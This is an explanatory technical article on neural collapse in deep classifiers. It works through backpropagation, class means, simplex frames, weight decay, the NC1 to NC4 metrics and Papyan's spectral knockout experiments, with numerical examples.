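# Neural collapse and class means: how features, backpropagated errors and weight decay shape the weights of trained classifiers

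## Features, backpropagated errors, class means and weight decay

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes, such as cat, dog or lorry. It is a chain of layers, each with a weight matrix, a table of adjustable numbers that determines what the layer computes. A training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times, and common image classifiers have tens of millions of weights, so one might expect the final matrices to be hard to interpret.

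In many well-trained classifiers, the numbers that a late layer computes for cats lie close to a single point, those for dogs lie close to another, and these points form a regular arrangement. The weight matrices are close to matrices that can be written down from a few such class averages, at least when training includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers still disagree about parts of the explanation, and following it takes some linear algebra and one complete pass through a small network.

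### One image, forwards and then backwards

Take a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers. A fully connected layer multiplies the vector h that it receives by its weight matrix W, which gives the pre-activations z = Wh, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of z. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the layer's own feature vector for that image, and the next layer receives it as its h. (Real networks usually add a constant to each pre-activation as well. The formulas here leave it out.)

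The last layer is a linear classifier with no nonlinear step. It reads the features of the penultimate layer and produces one number per class, the logits. Suppose there are three classes and, to keep the arithmetic small, only two penultimate features, h = (2, 1), with this weight matrix:

```
       0.9   0.15
W  =   0.3   0.09
      −0.5   1.00
```

Each row of W belongs to one class. The logits are Wh = (1.95, 0.69, 0). The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit (about 7, 2 and 1) and divides by the total, which gives the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the image belongs to the first class, the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on that class, −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. The loss would be zero only if the network put all its probability on the correct class.

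Training requires the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight, and backpropagation computes these derivatives from the output backwards. The loss equals −z₁ + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃). Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − y, where y = (1, 0, 0) is the "one-hot" label vector, with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The last layer's backpropagated error is therefore δ = p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The negative entry means that raising the first logit would lower the loss. The entries always add up to zero, because p and y each add up to one.

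The chain rule gives the previous layer's error by multiplying δ by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped), then multiplying each entry by the slope of the nonlinear function at that unit. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Both units in the example are active, so the penultimate layer's error is Wᵀδ ≈ (−0.26, 0.07). A slightly larger first feature would therefore reduce the loss, and a slightly larger second one would increase it. The same step repeats down to the first layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought this procedure to a wide audience in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and saw its ability to create useful new features as its advantage over simpler methods.

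Now for the weights. The weight in row i and column j of W multiplies the j-th feature and feeds the i-th logit, so a small change in it changes the loss by δᵢhⱼ times as much. Collecting these products in a table gives the outer product δhᵀ:

```
         −0.6   −0.3
δhᵀ  =    0.4    0.2
          0.2    0.1
```

For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the layer's error δ times its input features h, so every column is a multiple of δ and every row is a multiple of h. Papyan (2020) derives this formula for each layer of a fully connected network in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*.

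### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. Multiplying the gradient above by any vector v gives δ times the number hᵀv, so the output always lies along δ and the gradient has rank one. Similarly, multiplying a sum of C outer products, a₁b₁ᵀ + … + a_C b_Cᵀ, by v gives a combination of a₁ to a_C, so the sum has rank at most C, however many rows and columns it has.

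Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, prove a lemma that limits how much rank a single training step can add to a weight matrix. One example's gradient has rank at most one in a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small matrix to many patches of an image, the gradient's rank is at most the number of patches. A step that averages over a batch of B examples can therefore add at most B times as much rank.

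Exact rank is a brittle notion, though. Compare two matrices:

```
2   2            2.01   1.99
2   2            1.99   2.01
```

The left matrix has rank one and the right matrix has rank two, yet they behave almost identically. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a special set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The left matrix has singular values 4 and 0, while the right matrix has 4, along the direction (1, 1), and 0.02, along (1, −1). When researchers call a trained weight matrix low rank, they nearly always mean that it resembles the right matrix, with a few large singular values and many small ones. Where to draw the line between large and small is a choice. Galanti and colleagues divide the matrix by its norm and count the singular values above a tolerance, 0.001 by default. By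 that count the right matrix still has rank two, since 0.02/4 is 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01 it would have rank one.

### Class means and the spread around them

Each of the thousands of images in a training set has a feature vector and an error vector δ at every layer. The class mean of the features is their average over the training examples of one class, and the class mean of the errors is the average of δ over the same examples. The global mean is the average over all classes. Subtracting it from each class mean removes what the classes share and gives the centred class means, which show how the classes differ.

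The total spread of the features then splits exactly into the spread of the class means around the global mean and the spread of the examples around their class means. Suppose a single feature has the values 1 and 3 for two cats, and 7 and 9 for two dogs. The class means are 2 and 8, and the global mean is 5. The average squared distance from the global mean is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The class means lie 3 away from the global mean, which contributes 9, and each animal lies 1 away from its class mean, which contributes 1. The split is exact because an example's deviation from the global mean is the sum of its deviation from its class mean and the class mean's deviation from the global mean. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because deviations from the class mean average to zero within each class.

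With many features, covariance matrices replace these single numbers and record the spread in all directions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) writes the identity as Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W, where the terms are the total, between-class and within-class covariance. Σ_B is computed from C centred class means that add up to zero, so its rank is at most C − 1. Within-class variation can spread over as many directions as the layer has units. If Σ_W shrinks to zero, the features of the whole training set occupy only C points.

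### The simplex frame

If C unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. This cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1). Vectors that reach this limit form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame. They sum to zero and are as far apart as equal spacing allows.

With three classes the limit is −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. The frame consists of three vectors in a plane, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The matrix with these vectors as columns has rank two, and its two nonzero singular values both equal √1.5 ≈ 1.22. In general, a simplex frame of C vectors has C − 1 equal singular values and one that is zero. With four classes, the vectors point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. With ten classes the angles are about 96 degrees, and with a thousand they are almost 90 degrees.

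Papyan and colleagues define the simplex frame for any C by taking C perpendicular vectors of equal length, subtracting their average from each, and rescaling. Rotating or enlarging the result gives another simplex frame.

### After the training error reaches zero

The symmetry of the frame makes most sense when every class has the same number of training examples, so most of the research uses balanced classes. Papyan and colleagues cut the digit dataset MNIST down to 5,000 images per class for this reason. *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli's (2022) review of the theory, also assumes balance for most of its length.

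The other condition is that training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, as is common practice. Papyan and colleagues named this stretch the terminal phase of training. They dated its start from 99.9 per cent training accuracy (99.6 per cent for ImageNet), because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that can keep a network from reaching 100. In this phase they observed neural collapse, in which the penultimate features gather at their class means, the centred means approach a simplex frame, the classifier's rows line up with those means, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

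Training can continue after an image is classified correctly because its loss is still above zero. The example image above is already classified correctly, with probability 0.7 on the right class. Doubling every entry of W doubles the logits, which raises that probability to 0.91 and cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.10 without changing the decision. On correctly classified data, scaling up the weights therefore always lowers the loss, so the loss alone sets no limit on their size.

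### Weight decay

Weight decay supplies the limit. In its usual form it adds a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small positive number. The derivative of the penalty is λW. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, takes the average gradient G over a batch of B examples and moves the weights against it by a step of size η, the learning rate. With the penalty included, the update is

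W ← W − η(G + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − ηG.

Each step first shrinks the whole matrix by a tiny fraction and then adds the new gradient term. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, credit this shrinking form to Hanson and Pratt in 1988. They also show that it matches the penalty form for plain SGD but not for optimizers such as Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by the size of its past gradients, so it matters whether the decay is applied before or after the rescaling. Published values of λ aren't always directly comparable, because papers define it differently. Loshchilov and Hutter use λ for the shrinkage per step, which is ηλ here, and Galanti and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in the penalty, which doubles the decay for the same λ.

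Weight decay shrinks the weights by a tiny fraction at each step, and the effect compounds. Papyan and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 on all their datasets except ImageNet, with batches of 128. At a learning rate of 0.1, which is within the range they tried, plain SGD would multiply the weights by 0.99995 at each step. Any part of the weight matrix W that the gradients do not renew would halve in about 14,000 steps, or 35 passes through a training set of 50,000 images. Their optimizer also used momentum, a running sum of recent gradients, at a setting that makes the effect of each gradient and decay term roughly ten times larger, which shortens the halving time to three or four passes. They trained for 350 passes and first cut the learning rate after a third of them. By then the random initial values of W would have halved more than thirty times.

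Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analysed weight decay in a linear network. Some directions in weight space have no effect on the output for any training example. Without decay, a weight component in such a direction keeps its starting value because its gradient is zero. Even a very small decay shrinks it exponentially towards zero, so training arrives at the smallest weight vector that solves the problem. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that weight decay is essential for collapse in training runs of practical length.

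These pieces suggest why weight matrices should resemble class means. Papyan trained eight-layer networks on ten-class image sets, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, so the weight matrix between two hidden layers has about four million entries and could have rank as high as 2,048. Everything that training adds to this matrix is a sum of outer products of errors and features, δhᵀ. Within a class, the average of δhᵀ is the outer product of the mean error and the mean feature, plus the covariance between errors and features. This covariance is zero if either the errors or the features don't vary within the class. The ten classes then contribute only ten outer products, so their sum has rank at most ten. Weight decay removes whatever the gradients don't renew, so the matrix should end up responding to inputs along the feature means and producing outputs along the error means.

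The central questions are whether trained networks work this way, why their weights should reflect the geometry of two sets of class means, and how much of that is due to weight decay. The sketch relies on assumptions that can fail. Hidden layers may keep considerable within-class variation, and the class means drift throughout training, so the outer products added to the weight matrix early on need not match those added at the end.

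## Measurements of the last layer: neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks for the 2020 study that named neural collapse. They paired seven image collections, ranging from MNIST digits and SVHN street numbers to the thousand object classes of ImageNet, with three standard image classifiers: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They trained every network with cross-entropy loss and SGD with momentum 0.9, without augmenting the images (by random crops or flips, for example). On ImageNet, they used 600 images per class and trained for 300 passes with weight decay λ = 0.0001. On the other collections, they trained for 350 passes with λ = 0.0005.

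Most of the 480 networks were trained only to choose a learning rate. For each pairing, the researchers tried 10 rates on ImageNet or 25 on the other datasets and kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so their plots follow 21 networks. At intervals during training, they ran the whole training set through the network, recorded the penultimate features, and used them to compute the class means and the covariances Σ_B and Σ_W.

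### Computing the four properties

Suppose three balanced classes have centred means (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the two features vary independently around the class mean, each with variance 0.2.

The metric for within-class variation (NC1) is tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C. Here Σ_B is the average of the outer products of the three class means with themselves, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 2/3. The pseudoinverse Σ_B⁺ inverts the nonzero entries and leaves any zeros unchanged, so its diagonal entries are 0.5 and 1.5. The metric is therefore (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.13. The second feature contributes three times as much as the first because the class means lie closer together along it, which makes the same spread larger relative to the distances between them.

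Many papers use a simpler version, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which is 0.4/2.67 = 0.15 in this example. If we add a third feature that has variance 2 within every class and the same mean in all three classes, the original metric stays at 0.13 because Σ_B⁺ is zero along that feature, but the simpler ratio rises to 0.9. A small value of the original metric therefore means that the clusters are tight in the directions that separate the classes, but the features may still vary a lot in other directions. The simpler ratio is the stricter test of the claim that the features occupy only C points.

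Both versions divide by the between-class spread, although the 2020 paper states NC1 as Σ_W → 0. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, call the relative form more precise. Dividing every feature by ten would divide Σ_W by a hundred without making the classes easier to tell apart. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) adds that the ratio does not go to zero when all features, whatever their class, shrink to a single point.

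The 2020 study used three numbers to measure how far the class means are from a simplex frame (NC2). All three are zero for a perfect frame. The first is the standard deviation of the lengths of the centred means divided by their average. In the example the lengths are 2, 1.41 and 1.41, which gives 0.17. The second is the standard deviation of the pairwise cosines, which are −0.71, −0.71 and 0 in the example and give 0.33. The third is the average distance of these cosines from their target −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 here, and it equals 0.30. Papyan and colleagues also computed the three numbers for the rows of the classifier. Later papers often use a single number instead. They tabulate the inner products between all the centred means, scale the table so that its squared entries add up to one, and take its distance from the same table for a perfect frame. For the example, this distance is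 0.46.

To compare the classifier with the means (NC3), the researchers scaled the weight matrix and the matrix of centred means to unit size and took the squared distance between them. If the classifier's rows formed the perfect frame (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87), the squared distance in the example would be 0.07. The squared distance between unit-size matrices is 2 minus twice their inner product, so it is about 2 for unrelated matrices, whose inner product is near 0.

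NC4 is the share of test images that the classifier and the nearest-mean rule assign to different classes. For example, with the same classifier, an image with features (0.5, 0.7), measured from the global mean, has first two logits of 0.5 and 0.36, so the classifier picks class one. The squared distances to the first two means are 2.74 and 2.34, so the nearest-mean rule picks class two. The rules disagree because the first class's mean vector is longer than the others.

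### Why the first two properties bring the others with them

Suppose the features stay fixed and the last layer is the best classifier for them under squared error. Webb and Lowe showed in 1990 that its weights are then

W = MᵀΣ_T⁺/C,

where the columns of M are the centred class means. If NC1 holds exactly, Σ_W is zero and Σ_T = Σ_B = MMᵀ/C, which reduces the formula to W = M⁺, the pseudoinverse of M. If NC2 holds as well, the nonzero singular values of M are all equal, and the pseudoinverse of such a matrix is simply a multiple of Mᵀ. So the classifier's rows are proportional to the class means, which is NC3. The logits then rank the classes by the inner product of their centred means with the image's centred features. For means of equal length, the largest inner product belongs to the nearest mean, and that is NC4.

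Papyan and colleagues prove this and a counterpart for cross-entropy, in which the classifier is the max-margin one, the smallest set of weights that separates all classes by a fixed margin. Both results assume that the classifier is optimal for its features, which can fail to hold in a real network.

They also worked out why a simplex frame would be a good arrangement. If C points lie within distance one of the origin and each is blurred with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the error probability of the best linear classifier falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²) as σ shrinks, where β depends on the placement of the points. The largest possible β is C/(4(C − 1)), and only a simplex frame reaches it. This does not explain how gradient descent would find the frame.

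### The values in trained networks

In the 21 plotted networks, the metrics for all four properties fell during training, and they kept falling after the network had fitted essentially every training image. Their final values varied widely. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, read NC1 off the 2020 plots as about 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet. By this metric, the spread within classes on ImageNet had fallen but was still at least as large as the separation between classes.

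Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. It fell for three of the 21 networks, by as much as 2.7 points. All three were trained on CIFAR100 or ImageNet, the two datasets with the most classes.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, report NC1 and NC2 for fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, trained for 300 passes with squared error and λ = 0.00001. The values are averages over ten runs, at initialization and at the end of training. NC1 is the original metric and NC2 is the single-number version.

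| Data | NC1, start | NC1, end | NC2, start | NC2, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

NC1 fell by a factor of at least 300 in every case, while NC2 fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 7. Disagreement with the nearest-mean rule fell from about 0.9 to below 0.001. CIFAR-100 started with the largest NC1 and ended with the smallest, so harder data did not reliably mean weaker collapse here.

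### The same experiment with squared error

Squared error penalizes the squared distance between the logits and the one-hot label. Hui and Belkin, among others, had reported that classifiers trained with it are about as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy. It is also much easier to analyse. Han and colleagues repeated the 2020 study with squared error, keeping the three designs and the optimizer settings. They used the five datasets with ten classes each and left out CIFAR100 and ImageNet, because squared error needs an extra rescaling to work well with many classes.

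All four properties appeared again, and the features usually gathered at their class means faster than under cross-entropy. The exceptions were ResNet and DenseNet on STL10, which approached collapse more slowly or followed different trends. The researchers suspect this is because STL10's larger images, 96 pixels across instead of 32, make optimization harder.

The squared-error loss also splits into three parts. The first measures how far the classifier is from the best classifier for the current features. It became negligible early in training, so the premise of the squared-error theorem held approximately in these networks. The second depends on the class means and is smallest when the means and classifier form matching frames. The third comes from within-class variation passed through the classifier. The second part shrank fastest, which suggests that the class means spread out first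 and the clusters tightened over the rest of training.

They also measured NC1 on test images, for their own networks and for the cross-entropy networks of 2020. It still fell in many cases, but far more slowly, and it ended higher, so the strong form of collapse holds only for the training images. The final value on test images rose roughly with the difficulty of the data.

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found an even wider gap between the two losses. Under cross-entropy alone, 600 passes with Adam never brought the simpler NC1 ratio below 0.076, although the network classified every training image correctly from the tenth pass on. Rupa therefore switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 passes in the main experiments. The result shows that training for hundreds of passes after reaching 100 per cent training accuracy doesn't guarantee a very small NC1. It doesn't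 contradict the 2020 value for MNIST, because the optimizer and metric were different.

### Why the metrics stop above zero

Exact collapse is reached only in the limit, and real training stops after a fixed number of passes. The learning rate also falls during training, so the weights barely move towards the end. Zhao and colleagues give both reasons to explain why the metrics level off at small positive values. Han and colleagues also observed that the within-class covariance never reached zero in practice and kept full rank throughout.

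The difficulty of the task also affects how closely features gather around their class means. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with the settings they used for ImageNet, and found that the ratio of a class's typical spread to the length of its mean was 0.00075. On ImageNet the ratio is 0.33, a figure they take from Cui and colleagues. They add that everyday training, unlike the 2020 study, uses early stopping, which ends training before the features have gathered, and augmentation, which keeps adding variation within each class.

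The metrics also have different scales. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the smallest values of NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while the smallest NC1 was ten times lower. Part of this difference comes from the formulas, because NC1 is a ratio of squared lengths and the reported NC2 and NC3 are unsquared distances. Their NC3 starts near 1.41, the square root of 2, which is the distance between two unrelated unit-norm matrices. Their most collapsed SGD run ended with NC1 at 0.02 and NC3 at 0.13. The 2020 formula squares the distance, which would give an NC3 of 0.017, close to the NC1 value.

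With no natural zero to reach, researchers have to choose a threshold for collapse. Rupa calls a network collapsed when the NC1 ratio drops below 0.01, but relaxes this to 0.05 for shallow networks and some activation functions, where the ratio does not fall any lower. *The Sign Code* (2026) treats values below 0.1 as meaningful. It concludes that its networks trained on SVHN for 80 epochs had not collapsed, since their ratio stayed above 1 in most configurations. By that standard, the ImageNet networks of the founding study had not collapsed either. Zhao and colleagues judge each metric against its value at initialization and the best value in any of their runs. This is a reasonable way to compare optimizers on one task, but it can make a network with a poor starting value look more collapsed than it is. For example, a 95 per cent fall from the CIFAR-100 starting value of 48.1 would leave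 NC1 at 2.4.

Some of the disagreement about whether neural collapse happens comes from this choice. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* takes the hypothesis to be that each class shrinks to a single point, which would make the geometry within a class irrelevant. It cites earlier studies to reject this for both deep networks and the visual cortex. The ImageNet figures are good evidence against this literal version, but much weaker evidence against the claim that training moves the features of each class toward a single point.

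A small NC1 also doesn't determine the shape of the variation that remains. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class at random into two halves and computed how strongly the last hidden layer's units correlate with one another in each half. The correlations in the two halves differed 14 to 242 times more at the end of training than at initialization, even though NC1 had fallen sharply. Correlations ignore overall scale, so their pattern can become less stable while the total spread shrinks. Some of the effect came from units that output zero for every image of a class, which made up between 24 and 56 per cent of the layer for the average class. The effect was weaker but still present after the researchers corrected for those units.

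### Partial collapse

Zhao and colleagues found that the four properties, which the 2020 paper presented as deeply interconnected, do not always strengthen together. For each optimizer they took the run with the lowest NC3 among those with over 99 per cent training accuracy. NC1, NC2 and NC3 ended at 0.02, 0.19 and 0.13 with SGD, and at 0.01, 0.14 and 0.49 with AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. AdamW produced tighter clusters and a better frame, but its classifier lined up less well with the class means. The NC3 values of 0.13 and 0.49 correspond to inner products of 0.99 and 0.88 between the classifier and class-mean matrices, each scaled to unit size.

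They traced the mismatch with a further metric, NC0, the length of the sum of the classifier's rows. Centred class means add up to zero, so the rows of a classifier proportional to them must too. NC0 was about 0.00002 for the SGD run, but 8 for the AdamW run, where it had grown during training. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize a nonzero sum, because adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the logits of an image by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change. The rows of the max-margin classifier in the 2020 theorem do add up to zero, because it is the smallest classifier that separates the classes by a given margin. The rows of AdamW's classifier did not, so NC1 and NC2 could nearly hold without NC3 holding.

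*The Sign Code* reports a different split, in which the widest networks had class means close to a simplex frame but examples still widely scattered around them. We can therefore infer little about how tight the clusters are from a good NC2 value alone.

NC4 was the least informative metric. Zhao and colleagues found that it held whenever training accuracy approached 100 per cent, whatever the other metrics did, and dropped it from their main analysis. This is partly because any two rules that each classify 99 per cent of the images correctly can disagree on at most 2 per cent of them. Kothapalli defines the metric on the training images, where this limit is tightest, and describes it as a sanity check. The 2020 study used test images, on which the two rules can disagree more often, and the disagreement still tended to zero.

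### Weight decay in every run

These measurements show that the geometry appears across many designs and under two losses, but not why it appears. Han and colleagues state that every network in their study and in the 2020 study was trained with SGD, weight decay and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch. They leave each ingredient's role as an open question. Any of the three could be responsible, or gradient descent on the loss could produce the same geometry without them, perhaps more slowly. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also kept weight decay at a single value, and describe their results as purely correlational.

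The 2020 experiments used learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.25 on most datasets, but only two values of λ, both nonzero. They used only one value of λ on each dataset.

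## Measurements through the depth of the network

The metrics for neural collapse describe the features that enter the final classifier, but most of a deep network's weight matrices come earlier. For weight decay to leave one of these matrices with about C directions, both the features entering the layer and the errors backpropagated to it must have class structure. Papyan's study of spectra measured both at every layer.

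Papyan trained eight-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with the same loss, λ, number of passes and choice of learning rate as the 2020 study of neural collapse.

### The knockout test

For each layer, Papyan averaged hhᵀ over the training images. This second-moment matrix is the covariance Σ_T computed without subtracting the global mean. Its eigenvalues give the average squared size of the features along a set of perpendicular directions. Most of the eigenvalues form a continuous bulk, and a few are outliers. The knockout test identifies the source of the outliers.

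Suppose there are two classes and four features. The class means are (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 0, 0), and each feature varies independently within each class with variance 0.2. The second-moment matrix is then diagonal, with entries 9.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The first outlier, 9.2, comes from the global mean (3, 0, 0, 0), and the second, 1.2, comes from the difference between the classes.

Subtraction and projection can both remove the class means from the matrix A. Subtraction takes away the average of their outer products and leaves eigenvalues of 0.2 in all four directions. Projection removes everything in the plane that contains the two means by replacing A with PAP, where P = I − MM⁺ and the columns of M are the class means. This leaves eigenvalues of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Both methods remove the outliers and keep the bulk. Projecting out the last two features instead would have left both outliers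 unchanged.

Papyan used projection on the layers of the trained networks and plotted the 750 largest eigenvalues before the knockout against those after it. Eigenvalues that the knockout doesn't affect lie on the diagonal. The bulk stayed there, while the top C eigenvalues left the diagonal and dropped towards the bulk. Papyan used the same method to attribute the largest outlier to the global mean.

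In the early layers, the class means were too small to produce any eigenvalues outside the bulk. The means grew with depth, and on one of the datasets the C outliers separated from the bulk at around the fourth or fifth layer.

The class-mean eigenvalues, excluding the top one, which belongs to the global mean, also became more equal with depth. The ratio of the largest to the smallest fell from layer to layer until they were of similar size. This amounts to measuring NC2 at each layer, since centred class means form a simplex frame exactly when their C − 1 nonzero singular values are equal.

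### Errors for labels that the example does not have

The errors are nearly zero late in training, so Papyan computed an error for every possible label, including the wrong ones. For the image with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and true class one, the real error at the output is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If its label had been class two, the error would have been (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and for class three (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). These counterfactual errors pass back through the network by the same chain-rule steps as the real one. In all averages, Papyan weighted each error by the probability that the network gives to its label, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

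Suppose training changes the probabilities to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The real error shrinks to (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). The error for label two is (0.98, −0.99, 0.01), which is as large as before and has a clear direction, but it now has less weight.

Averaging the errors over the images of class c, separately for each wrong label c′, gives C(C − 1) class-by-label means, or 90 with ten classes. Averaging each class's means over the wrong labels gives its error mean. Papyan left out the true label because its errors average to almost zero at the end of training.

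This differs from the class mean of the real errors, which enters the gradient, but the two are closely related. The weighted counterfactual errors of one image add up to zero at every layer, because each backward step is linear in the error for a given image. The real error is therefore minus the weighted sum of the wrong-label errors, divided by the probability of the true class. In the example, the weighted average of the wrong-label errors is (0.7, −0.47, −0.23), and multiplying it by −0.3/0.7 gives the real error, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Late in training, when the true class has a probability near one for every image, Papyan's error means point almost exactly opposite to the class means of the real errors. The two sets of means have the same span, so a finding about one carries over to the other.

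When Papyan projected out the C error means, the C largest outliers disappeared from the errors' second-moment matrix. Papyan then projected out the class-by-label means as well, which removed a group of smaller outliers that Papyan loosely counts as C².

Both groups were clearest near the output and faded towards the input. On one dataset the C outliers separated from the bulk at around the fifth or sixth layer, and on another some of the smaller group separated only by the seventh. The error means were also close to perpendicular near the output and less so further back. The chain rule may explain this. Each backward step multiplies an image's error by the slopes of the units for that image, so two images of the same class receive different errors wherever they activate different units, and these differences accumulate over the layers.

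The errors in early layers can remain varied even as class accounts for less of their variation. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) prove for a type of residual network that the effective rank of the errors, a count of directions that gives less weight to weak ones, is at every layer at least a fixed fraction of its value at the output.

Both kinds of class structure are strongest near the output and weak in the early layers, where the idea that a weight matrix is a sum of C outer products has the least support.

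### Outliers in the Fisher matrix and the Hessian

Researchers first noticed outlying eigenvalues in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions of weight space. Sagun and colleagues found in 2016 and 2017 that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes, but their networks had only thousands of weights. Papyan confirmed this for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. Its Hessian has almost 10¹⁵ entries, too many to store, so Papyan estimated the distribution of its eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by a modest number of vectors.

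The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. One contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the other contains the curvature of the logits as functions of the weights. The first part is the Fisher matrix. Let g be the gradient for one image and one possible label, written as one vector over all the weights. The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over all images and labels, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it. It is therefore a second-moment matrix of counterfactual gradients, and the same class and label averages apply to it.

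On MNIST, removing the Fisher matrix from the Hessian eliminated the Hessian's outliers, and removing the other part shrank its bulk considerably. Papyan then examined the Fisher matrix of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR10 with 136 images per class. On a logarithmic scale, its eigenvalues formed three groups. Subtracting the part due to the C class means of the gradients removed the C outliers on the right. Subtracting the part due to the class-by-label means removed a small group on the left, and subtracting the variation within each class and label removed the main bulk in the middle. The class-by-label group can lie below the bulk, which may be why earlier plots on a linear scale missed it. Longer training moved this group away from the bulk, and more training images moved the two together.

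As with the real gradients, if features and errors are uncorrelated within a class, the class's mean gradient at one layer is the product of its feature mean and its error mean. Its mean gradient for a wrong label c′ is the product of the same feature mean and the class-by-label error mean. Multiplying each class's feature mean by its error mean would then give the C outliers, and the C(C − 1) class-by-label means would give the smaller group.

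Clustered inputs are enough to produce this pattern, even in a single softmax layer. Papyan also worked out the expected Fisher matrix of such a layer applied to C Gaussian clusters, each centred at a distance t along its own axis, with noise of variance one. The classifier spreads a total probability α equally over the wrong classes. With ten classes, t = 10 and α = 0.1, Papyan's formulas give 10 eigenvalues of about 1.02, 80 of about 0.13, and a bulk at about 0.02. In a deep network the outliers are evidence that the gradients cluster by class, but they don't show how much of the clustering comes from training.

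### Pairing the means class by class

The knockouts on the Fisher matrix used averages of the gradients, so they do not test whether those averages are products of feature means and error means. Papyan tested this with two approximations of a layer's part of the Fisher matrix.

Martens and Grosse introduced KFAC in 2015 to speed up training. It averages the second-moment matrices of the features and of the errors over all classes, then takes the Kronecker product of the two averages. The eigenvalues of this product are all the products of one eigenvalue from each matrix. Papyan's alternative, CFAC, forms a Kronecker product for each class and then averages these products over the classes.

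Suppose there are two classes with no variation within them, and both the feature means and the error means are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The exact matrix has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with one nonzero eigenvalue per class, and CFAC reproduces them. In KFAC, both second-moment matrices are half the identity, so all four eigenvalues are 0.25. This happens because KFAC also combines each class's feature mean with the other class's error mean. With ten classes, KFAC can produce 100 large eigenvalues where the exact matrix has ten.

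Papyan compared the spectra at every layer on the three datasets. KFAC's outliers were clearly misplaced. CFAC's outliers matched the measured ones much better in the deeper layers, and almost perfectly in the seventh and eighth layers on CIFAR10, though they were slightly shifted in the sixth and seventh layers on FashionMNIST. In the early layers, how well CFAC's outliers matched depended on the dataset, and in the second layer on CIFAR10 they were as far off as KFAC's.

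This is the best evidence in the study that the two sets of means combine class by class, since KFAC contains the same means and fails. However, CFAC also keeps all of the variation within each class, so its success cannot be attributed to the means alone. The comparison is only between spectra, and two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but quite different eigenvectors.

### What a knockout can prove

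Papyan defines an outlier as attributable to a matrix if the outlier visually disappears when that matrix is knocked out, but gives no numerical threshold. The scatter plots show logarithms of eigenvalues, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each panel, so the reader has to judge by eye whether an outlier has joined the bulk.

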